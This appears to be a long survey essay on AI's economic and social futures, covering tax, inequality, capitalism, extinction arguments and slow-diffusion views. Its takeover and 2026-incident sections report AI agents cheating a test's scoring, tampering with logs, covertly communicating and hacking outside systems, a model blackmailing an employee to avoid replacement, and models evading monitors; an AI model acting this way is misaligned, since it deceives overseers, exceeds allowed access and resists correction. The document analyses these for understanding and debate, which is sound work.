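Even if owners spent enough to avoid a slump, governments would lose revenue, because most tax wages more heavily than profits. Britain's official forecaster has estimated how much this could cost. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) compares a baseline, in which wages and salaries stay at 40 percent of GDP, with a scenario in which AI cuts them to 20 percent by 2075–76. (The 40 percent leaves out employers' contributions and the earnings of the self-employed. With these, the British labour share has been about 55 percent since the mid-1980s.)

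GDP is the same in both cases, but tax revenue falls from about 38 percent of GDP to under 35 percent in the AI scenario. On average, the government collects 46 percent of wages and 27 percent of profits in tax. Moving 20 percent of GDP from wages to profits therefore lowers tax revenue by 20 × (0.46 − 0.27), or 3.8 percent of GDP.

That is a large loss, but the British government already faces a larger rise in spending. In the same baseline, public spending before interest rises from 40 to 49 percent of GDP over the period, mainly because of pensions and health care for an ageing population. The Office for Budget Responsibility calls its AI scenario "highly stylised" and says the fall in wages is at the upper end of the range economists have explored. The scenario leaves tax rates unchanged, but a government could recover the whole loss by taxing the extra profits at the same rate as wages.

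Collecting that tax could be difficult. The scenario assumes that existing taxes would capture the extra profits, but the gains from AI might go to companies abroad. Carvalho expects this problem to be worst outside the United States, because an American AI company can hold its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its foreign subsidiaries for using it. He argues that even the US government might have to "strike a deal" with AI companies over taxes, which would give the companies a say in government spending.

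Faster growth could also make capital harder to tax. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are and puts all new investment in the other country. The low-tax country ends up with twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade if the interest rate is 5 percent, and after a year if it is 100 percent. They conclude that countries would have to coordinate their taxes to keep inequality within bounds.

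Mason (2026) thinks the political struggle over these gains would bring capitalism down. For *Will AI kill capitalism?*, he built a wargame about Britain with five factions: the state, established companies such as Tesco and the high-street banks, workers, the American AI giants, and China. They compete over six electoral cycles until 2060. Their tactics range from coexistence to a mass strike or a ban on corporate ownership of AI, and the factions remember how the others treated them earlier. If support for democratic, centrist government falls below 40 percent, the state must ally with either domestic companies or the American giants to avoid running out of money.

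Mason played the game with people and ran it tens of thousands of times on a computer with varying inputs. He reports that no starting values produced stable capitalism by 2060. As long as the state stayed democratic, it nearly always sided with domestic business and workers against the American companies, even though this meant accepting second-rate AI and lower productivity. In "a large number of instances" Britain became post-capitalist.

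Outsiders can check very little of this. Mason explains some of the rules in words, but gives no formulas for how a strike or a ban changes wages, profits and votes. He doesn't define stable capitalism, and he reports the results without counts. Running a game many times shows how much its outcome depends on the inputs, but every run shares the same rules. One of Mason's rules reflects his view that once wages collapse, "there is only corporation tax" to fund the state. In the Office for Budget Responsibility's scenario, wages halve and still bring in about 9 percent of GDP, and consumption taxes remain too. (Mason also reports the Office's highest estimate of AI's effect on productivity as 0.8 percent over ten years. It is 0.8 percentage points a year, or about 8 percent over ten years.)

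The game is still useful for thinking about who might ally with whom, which economic models usually leave out. But capitalism can be unstable without ending. If Britain protected its companies from American ones, it would still have private owners, and probably wages.

### Why owners might gain power

The opposite prediction is that AI will make money more powerful. Today, an investor who wants a better rocket or a new drug has to find talented people, who are scarce, hard to identify and often more attached to their own projects than to a high salary. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, yet fell far behind. If AI could do the work of talented people, investors could run as many copies of the best system as they could afford. Money would then buy results more reliably, and people without money would lose their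 main source of bargaining power, their labour.

Workers would also lose influence over governments. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, quotes the head of an AI company as saying that the balance of power in a democracy is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value." According to Carvalho, rich Europeans in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up some wealth and power partly because they feared strikes and revolts, and supported public schools and health care because they needed capable workers. If machines could staff the factories and the army, owners would have neither reason to make such concessions. They might then oppose a basic income or start to dismantle the welfare state.

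Trammell and Patel examine what would happen to inequality, starting from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the hammers, this correction stops, and nearly all income goes to capital, as in Restrepo's model.

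From then on, small differences in saving add up. If capital earns 10 percent a year, a family that reinvests everything will have 117 times its original wealth after 50 years, while a family that spends half of its returns will have 11 times. Many families would start with almost nothing. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent own no stocks. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own home, which would contribute little to an automated economy.

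Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient could reach about 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. It would rise further if the rich saved at a higher rate.

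They don't think this outcome is inevitable. As long as democracy lasts, redistribution should become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work. They also doubt that people would lose all political power along with their jobs, since the ability to cause destruction is also a source of power, and AI may spread it widely. This is not very reassuring, because it relies on a threat that everyone has good reason to suppress.

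Critics have attacked several parts of the argument. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that it involves many separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated and possibly absurd assumptions. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to assume that AI will be able to do everything while property law stays the same.

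Thompson's objection is serious. A share certificate has value only because courts and police will enforce it. If AI systems did all the work of courts, police and armies, today's owners would keep their wealth only as long as those systems respected their claims. Trammell and Patel say they are exploring what follows from Piketty's model, so their conclusions apply only if people stay in control and property remains secure.

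Other economists question whether ownership has to become so concentrated. MIT's *What Will U.S. Capitalism Look Like in 50 Years?* quotes Daron Acemoglu, who sees "nothing inevitable" about this concentration and wants companies to build AI that helps people do new and more sophisticated tasks. That approach could work while people still have something to contribute, but Trammell and Patel think it has no hope of working permanently.

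Carvalho fears that a few AI companies, backed by their governments, could take over much of the world economy. A business that has dismissed its staff and come to rely on one supplier's AI can hardly refuse when the supplier raises the price. He thinks such a takeover became less likely after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a capable model could be cheap to build. Cheap AI would spread power among companies and countries, but workers would still lose their bargaining power.

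### Feudalism, or capitalism without workers

Some writers think that capitalism is already turning into a kind of feudalism. Carvalho discusses the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who calls the new system "technofeudalism". In this view, users depend on a few large platforms and produce data for them without pay, much as serfs depended on a lord's land and had to work on it. Saito's *Techno-Capitalism and the Perfect Dictatorship* similarly calls the owners of technology companies "cloudalists".

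Carvalho doubts that today's platforms are such a great change, since they still need skilled employees. He thinks an economy run by AI could be worse than feudalism. A feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food and a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate, and custom obliged him to protect them. An owner of robots would need none of them. The comparison with feudalism captures inherited rank and dependence on a few owners, but leaves out the forced labour on which feudal lords lived.

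Ganz rejects the comparison and calls it a myth that the technology barons promote. He sees the spread of AI as "normal capitalism", in which owners try to raise profits and weaken their workers, and he expects wage labour to continue. Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026) similarly forecasts that employers will use AI to make jobs less skilled and hold down pay. But Marxists disagree about this too. Villarreal argues in *Marxism in the Age of AI* (2026) that artificial general intelligence is a real prospect and would bring "a new economic logic".

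People disagree about this partly because they define capitalism differently. Dillow (2026), in *Marx on AI*, defines it by class division, with capitalists holding more power than workers. Under that definition, an economy in which owners no longer need workers could still be capitalist, but it could not be under a definition that requires wage labour.

Some proposals would end capitalism without ending work. Balakrishnan (2022), in *Swan Song of the Ultraleft*, reviews a book in which Aaron Benanav criticises the idea that capitalism destroys itself by making labour obsolete. *Socialism After AI*, in The Ideas Letter, describes a socialist alternative that Benanav has since designed. It keeps markets, but firms compete on goals that citizens choose democratically, not on returns to private shareholders.

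| Outcome | Has capitalism ended if it requires wage labour? | Has it ended if it requires only private ownership and markets? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall by half, but most people still live by working | No | No |
| Machines do all work, and private owners trade with one another (Trammell and Patel) | Yes | No |
| Machines do all work, and a public fund owns half of all capital | Yes | Borderline |
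| Rich families produce everything they need on their own estates (Carvalho) | Yes | Yes, because markets have mostly gone |
| People work, and firms compete on democratic goals (Benanav) | Yes, because private profit no longer guides firms | Yes, for the same reason |

The definition of capitalism matters most for the economy that Trammell and Patel describe, in which almost everyone has lost their wages but stock markets and property rights remain. They think the main reason to keep private property in such an economy is to spread ownership of capital, and the power that comes with it, among many people. Without that aim, they write, a society might as well give all capital to the state and share the output equally.

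## The view that AI will end human civilisation

Trammell and Patel assume that people stay in control of the machines in their economy of owners without workers. Those who expect AI to end civilisation think people could lose that control for good, and perhaps their lives. In the best-known account, a superintelligent AI takes control quickly and against its makers' wishes. In a newer account, people hand over control gradually, perhaps over decades, because each step benefits whoever takes it.

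### A sudden takeover

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could also design better machines than people can. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) compares the process to a rocket that launches another rocket. A later section examines whether this process would work. The argument for catastrophe requires only an AI far more intelligent than people, which ordinary research might also produce over a longer time.

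Such an AI would be much less dangerous if it reliably wanted what its makers wanted, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it wouldn't. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can yet reliably read its goals off those numbers. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training and very different behaviour later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors survive because sweet foods were rich in energy, but people now sweeten their drinks with substances that contain almost none.

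Almost any goal, however strange, is easier to reach with more energy, money and computing power, and hard to reach after someone has switched the AI off. AIs with very different goals would therefore have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and might not leave people alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that human bodies are made of useful atoms, and that people need many other resources to live. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this passage and a blog post by Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI. Altman thought it likely that a dangerous AI "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and would wipe people out while pursuing something else.

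Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would get the chance to notice the problem and fix it, because engineers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to take over. What they learn has to work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to take over, much as a space probe has to work after launch, when nobody can reach it for repairs. An AI that knew it was being tested would also have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it.

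*Book Review* spells out conditions that the book's title omits: everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under roughly present conditions and with roughly current techniques. The reviewer agrees, but would say "probably dies". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the default outcome in the book's argument, so a better science of AI could still prevent it. Yudkowsky has little hope of that. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls Yudkowsky's post from April Fool's Day 2022, which announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity".

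The argument requires four claims to be true: that AI will far exceed people, that its goals will differ from the intended ones, that it will gain by taking resources and avoiding shutdown, and that people won't correct it in time. If someone gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of catastrophe is 41 percent, but at 50 percent for each claim it falls to 6 percent. Moderate disagreement about each claim can therefore lead to large disagreement about the conclusion.

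*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., April 2025) presents the argument as a story with dates, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises. In late 2025 a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds enormous data centres and concentrates on AI that can improve AI, because it believes that whoever automates AI research first will leave everyone else behind. During 2026 its systems begin to do real research while Chinese spies try to steal them. In March 2027 the systems become better than the best human coders at programming AI. By the summer, hundreds of thousands of AI systems, each far smarter than any person, are doing research in OpenBrain's data centres. The company must then choose whether to slow down or race on. In the version where it races on, AI eventually kills almost everyone.

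By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their dates back. They now expected AI to take over coding completely in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034. The delay matters a great deal for anyone preparing, but it doesn't change the four claims. Their story depends on AI automating AI research, which may be close. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that these companies believe they could be close to achieving this. They saw a real risk that AI's abilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories, who include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

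### A gradual loss of control

People could also lose control even if every AI did what its users asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, but more because these institutions need people in order to function.

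Shops sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because other people need their work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police and troops, who can refuse an order to shoot. Culture has a similar safeguard, because ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to disappear with them.

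These pressures would fade as AI replaced people, much as Carvalho expects owners' concessions to workers to fade. Kulveit and colleagues add that competition would push even reluctant owners and governments to replace people with AI. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a country with human commanders might lose a war to one commanded by faster machines. People would also have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to acquire, so they would become replaceable sooner.

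In the milder version of this future, people grow richer but lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art in some ways flourishes more than ever but who have little influence within the states where they live. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford to live. A gradual loss of control could therefore end in extinction even if no AI set out to kill anyone.

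Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, as discussed in the previous section, would help people financially but could make the political problem worse, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments have less need to answer to taxpayers. Norway, though, earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, partly because it had strong institutions before it found oil. But Norwegians still staff the country's ministries, courts and army, and in the scenario machines would do much of that work too.

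This account doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities, so evidence that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, doesn't refute it. A slow pace would help, though, because people would have more time to notice what was happening and more chances to change course while they still could.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they would use those chances. He objects that in such scenarios each harm makes the next worse, and nobody organises serious opposition. He expects major conflict over AI, possibly well before the technology can do what people fear, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. Something like this may have begun in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate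 breaks containment* (2026).

Opposition makes a quiet, gradual loss of human power less likely, but it may fail. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could help governments predict and suppress protest, and that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In January 2026, one of Kulveit's co-authors wrote that AI could be more likely than not to cause human extinction, either quickly or gradually, and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI (*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Imagining the Digital Future, 2026).

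### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with Redwood Research, a safety research group. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. METR concluded in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

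Less dramatic cases support the same conclusion. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and dozens more that METR has documented across all the major AI companies. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally gave a model a hacking test that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

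These incidents are good evidence that training does not reliably give AI the goals its makers intend, since nobody had asked for a break-in. They also show agents seeking unauthorised access because it was useful for something else. In an earlier experiment relevant to shutdown, an Anthropic model placed in a fictional company blackmailed an employee who was going to replace it.

The July incident is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were preoccupied with a test score, which is very different from seeking lasting power over people. They were skilled hackers but not superintelligent. People also found out what the agents had done and could examine it in detail, so the incident doesn't show whether a more capable AI could avoid correction.

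It may be getting easier for AI systems to avoid human oversight. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, describes how people can catch problems in tests before release, by monitoring a system in use, and in investigations afterwards. In December 2026 the institute reported that newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. The models are also better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the researchers gave those instructions, the results measure what models can do and are weak evidence of what they would do unprompted. The findings make it more plausible that people won't correct AI in time, though oversight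 could become harder and still be possible.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) denies that the break-in or the blackmail is evidence of rogue AI. Archer argues that a person whose plan led to something absurd would stop and ask what the request was for, and that an AI that carries on has reached the limits of its intelligence. In this view, it is contradictory to imagine an AI intelligent enough to overpower humanity but too literal-minded to see that nobody wanted this.

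This is a fair objection to stories in which an AI destroys the world because it misunderstands an instruction. But Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence would fully understand its makers, and doubt that it would care what they want. A successful fraudster, for example, knows exactly what his victim wants and still cheats him.

### The case against

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, checks each step of the argument against evidence from 2023 to 2025. He finds no AI that kept improving itself. Experiments produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and human researchers made every major design advance. Performance improved smoothly as companies added data and computing power, with no sign of sudden acceleration. Each improvement also took more effort. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected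 $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

On misalignment, El Louadi argues that invented facts and biased answers are ordinary engineering faults. He adds that models tend to flatter and agree with their users, which looks more like excessive deference than a pursuit of power.

His MMLU figures are weak evidence of diminishing returns, because scores can't exceed 100 percent and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, however quickly their abilities grow. The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are also weaker evidence than he suggests, because Good's prediction was about machines that are better than people at designing machines, and none existed during that time.

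Part of El Louadi's November 2025 paper is now out of date. El Louadi writes that nobody has observed AI with strategic awareness of its own, which is much harder to maintain after AI agents cooperated for days to deceive a scoring system. El Louadi also calls current models narrow, but in 2026 models helped settle famous open problems in mathematics. The point about self-improvement has held up better, since AI companies say only that they may be close to automating their research. It is also still true that nobody has seen a lethal misaligned superintelligence, though the people who fear one don't expect to see it in advance.

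El Louadi's other criticism is political. Drawing on Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, who studies how companies profit from personal data, he argues that talk of extinction distracts the public from a few companies' growing power. He says four firms control 90 percent of computing power. He thinks such firms can present themselves as the only credible guardians against disaster and so escape privacy and competition rules. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar complaint, that speculation about the future crowds out work on discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

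This may be a good reason to change what governments spend their time on, but it is no evidence about whether AI will escape control, since a company can profit from a true warning. The accusation also fits some of the people giving the warnings badly. Coxon, for example, left his employer to criticise it. Kulveit and colleagues see corporate power as part of the danger, because companies that earn money by replacing people use that money to obtain laws that let them replace more. Anyone worried about concentrated power therefore has a reason to take the gradual route seriously, and limits on that power could reduce both problems.

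### What researchers and forecasters expect

Some prominent researchers think the risk is high. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50 percent. In September 2026 a senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). People who speak out may not be typical of their field, so surveys are a better guide to what most researchers think.

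The most detailed figures come from a 2023 survey that AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 authors of papers at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, took part. One version of the question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the 1,321 answers to this version. The median was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. (Kauk also put the question to 241 AI models, whose median answer was 10 percent. He thinks they were probably repeating what people have written.)

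The response rate was 15 percent, and worried researchers might have been more likely to answer. The organisers tried to prevent this by paying participants and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. They also looked separately at respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and found the same median of 5 percent.

The estimates are also imprecise because they may depend on the question's wording. The organisers asked some respondents, chosen at random, only about disaster caused by a human inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, higher than the median for disaster from any cause. Disaster from one cause cannot be more likely than disaster from any cause, so the difference must come from the wording or from chance. The survey shows that many researchers take the possibility seriously, but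 it can't distinguish a 5 percent risk from a 10 percent risk.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers with the open question "What worries you most about AI?" According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, their answers suggest that extinction is not their main concern. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at only 4 percent. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

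A third survey shows how much experts' estimates of the risk depend on the pace of AI progress. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The table gives the median answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

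| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe on this scale could be far less severe than extinction. However, the question excludes a future in which people survive but permanently lose their influence, so these figures provide little information about gradual disempowerment.

Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything so deadly could happen. The survey closed on 10 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. By November, more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

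## The view that AI will change society over decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. Predictions that AI will end work, capitalism or civilisation usually assume that people will put AI to use soon after it becomes capable, an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor think is wrong.

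They use the word "normal" to describe AI today, to predict its future, and to say how people should treat it. They see today's AI as a tool. They expect it to spread like earlier general-purpose technologies, such as steam and electricity, which most of the economy came to use and which kept improving. They also think people can stay in control of AI without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. This is their median forecast, with no probabilities attached, and they don't try to predict what comes after the future it describes. They write that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile.

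### Four stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's spread from the laboratory to the rest of society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people start using the products, and finally organisations and laws change to make good use of them. The table is based on slides that Narayanan made from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

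| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
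| Reorganisation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Success at one stage may be weak evidence of success at the next. The language model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, quotes this example along with the broader claim that the easier a task is to test, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

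The later stages also slow the earlier ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers needed data from real roads to build each new version and could try harder roads only once the cars were safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to be more like driving than chess. Much of a firm's knowledge is secret or exists only in its employees' heads, so AI cannot learn it from the internet. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies limit the speed of these experiments.

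### The sepsis alarm

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors can do serious harm, and their main example is from hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The model seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research in which only 12 percent of the model's alerts were correct. The model may have performed poorly partly because it treated antibiotics as a warning sign, although a doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

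Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It did better than the old version at all four. With the alarm set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old version.

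Most of the alarms would still be false. Of every 1,000 patients counted at the University of Michigan, about 41 developed sepsis. The alarm would go off for about 190 patients, of whom 25 had sepsis. Hospitals also cannot copy one another's settings, because catching 60 percent of cases required a threshold of 14 out of 100 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. In August 2025, three years after the new version came out, 95 health care organisations used it and more than 100 still used the old one.

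This case supports only part of the argument. Hundreds of hospitals installed the first model even though it worked badly, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them locally. Concern about safety did little to slow adoption, but the benefits still came slowly. That is less reassuring than if hospitals waited until a tool was safe. The first model was also a fairly simple statistical formula, so the case is better evidence about hospitals than about what today's AI can do.

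Hospitals seem to adopt AI faster when doctors can easily check its output. According to industry data cited in *the deployment has already happened*, a 2026 newsletter, two thirds of hospitals that use Epic now have "ambient" AI tools, which typically listen to a consultation and draft the notes. This figure doesn't measure how many doctors use them.

### The position in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI a transformative technology but still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They are also more openly critical of people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption. If AI finds promising drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, they want to know whether trials could be sped up, perhaps by running some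 tests in computer simulations. They regard resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an obstacle to progress.

Their treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed more, as the original essay barely discussed it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system could not overcome them by improving its own design. They thought researchers were nowhere close to a self-improvement loop. But they added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. Measuring progress towards it is now the first item on their research agenda. This is consistent with their 2025 position, but they now take the possibility seriously.

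They have also argued that superintelligence would offer less than people expect. Speed gives machines a decisive advantage at chess, but chance plays a large part in events like elections, which trained people may already predict about as well as anyone can. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply, offers protein shape prediction as a counterexample. Human researchers had plateaued at about 40 percent accuracy before AlphaFold, an AI system, reached about 90 percent. The example shows that people can mistake their own limits for the limits of what is possible. It is weaker evidence about adoption, since someone still has to turn a protein's shape into a drug and test the drug on patients.

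### How long earlier technologies took

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so its owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine.

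At first, many owners added electric motors to this arrangement, each turning a shaft for a group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on one floor of a lighter building, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) places this shift between 1880 and 1930 and considers the energy savings less important than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

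Productivity gains in American manufacturing arrived abruptly in the 1920s, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). Electricity supplied just over 50 percent of the sector's power in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity growth rose from less than 1 percent a year over about three decades to more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

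The long delay had several causes. Old factories still worked, so replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity from large power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Wages mattered too. After 1920, industrial workers earned 50 to 70 percent more per hour, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which David and Wright connect with the end of mass immigration from Europe. Once power was cheap, labour was expensive and there was money for new factories, manufacturing changed within about ten years. Electricity is a good precedent for a slow start, but it doesn't imply that change stays slow once it begins.

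Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, about a century after Watt's invention, when high-pressure engines, railways and steamships had spread. Crafts also found that computers and communications technology raised growth more, and much sooner, so the delay varies between technologies.

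*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but newer technologies arrived sooner. This supports people who expect AI to spread quickly, but the lag measures only how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how widely people use it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, while falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

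New AI models reach people with little delay, since a company can offer one to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this makes AI feel faster than the internet did. People in the 1990s had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper and connections faster. Now people have to decide whether to use a new tool as soon as they hear of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people usually decide not to.

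A successful reorganisation can look like a failure at first, because measured productivity may fall before it rises. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces 100 units a year, then has 10 of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units. Official statistics mostly don't count the redesign as output, so they show a 10 percent fall in productivity. If the firm then makes 110 units with the same staff, measured productivity rises by 22 percent, although the firm is only 10 percent more productive than before the redesign.

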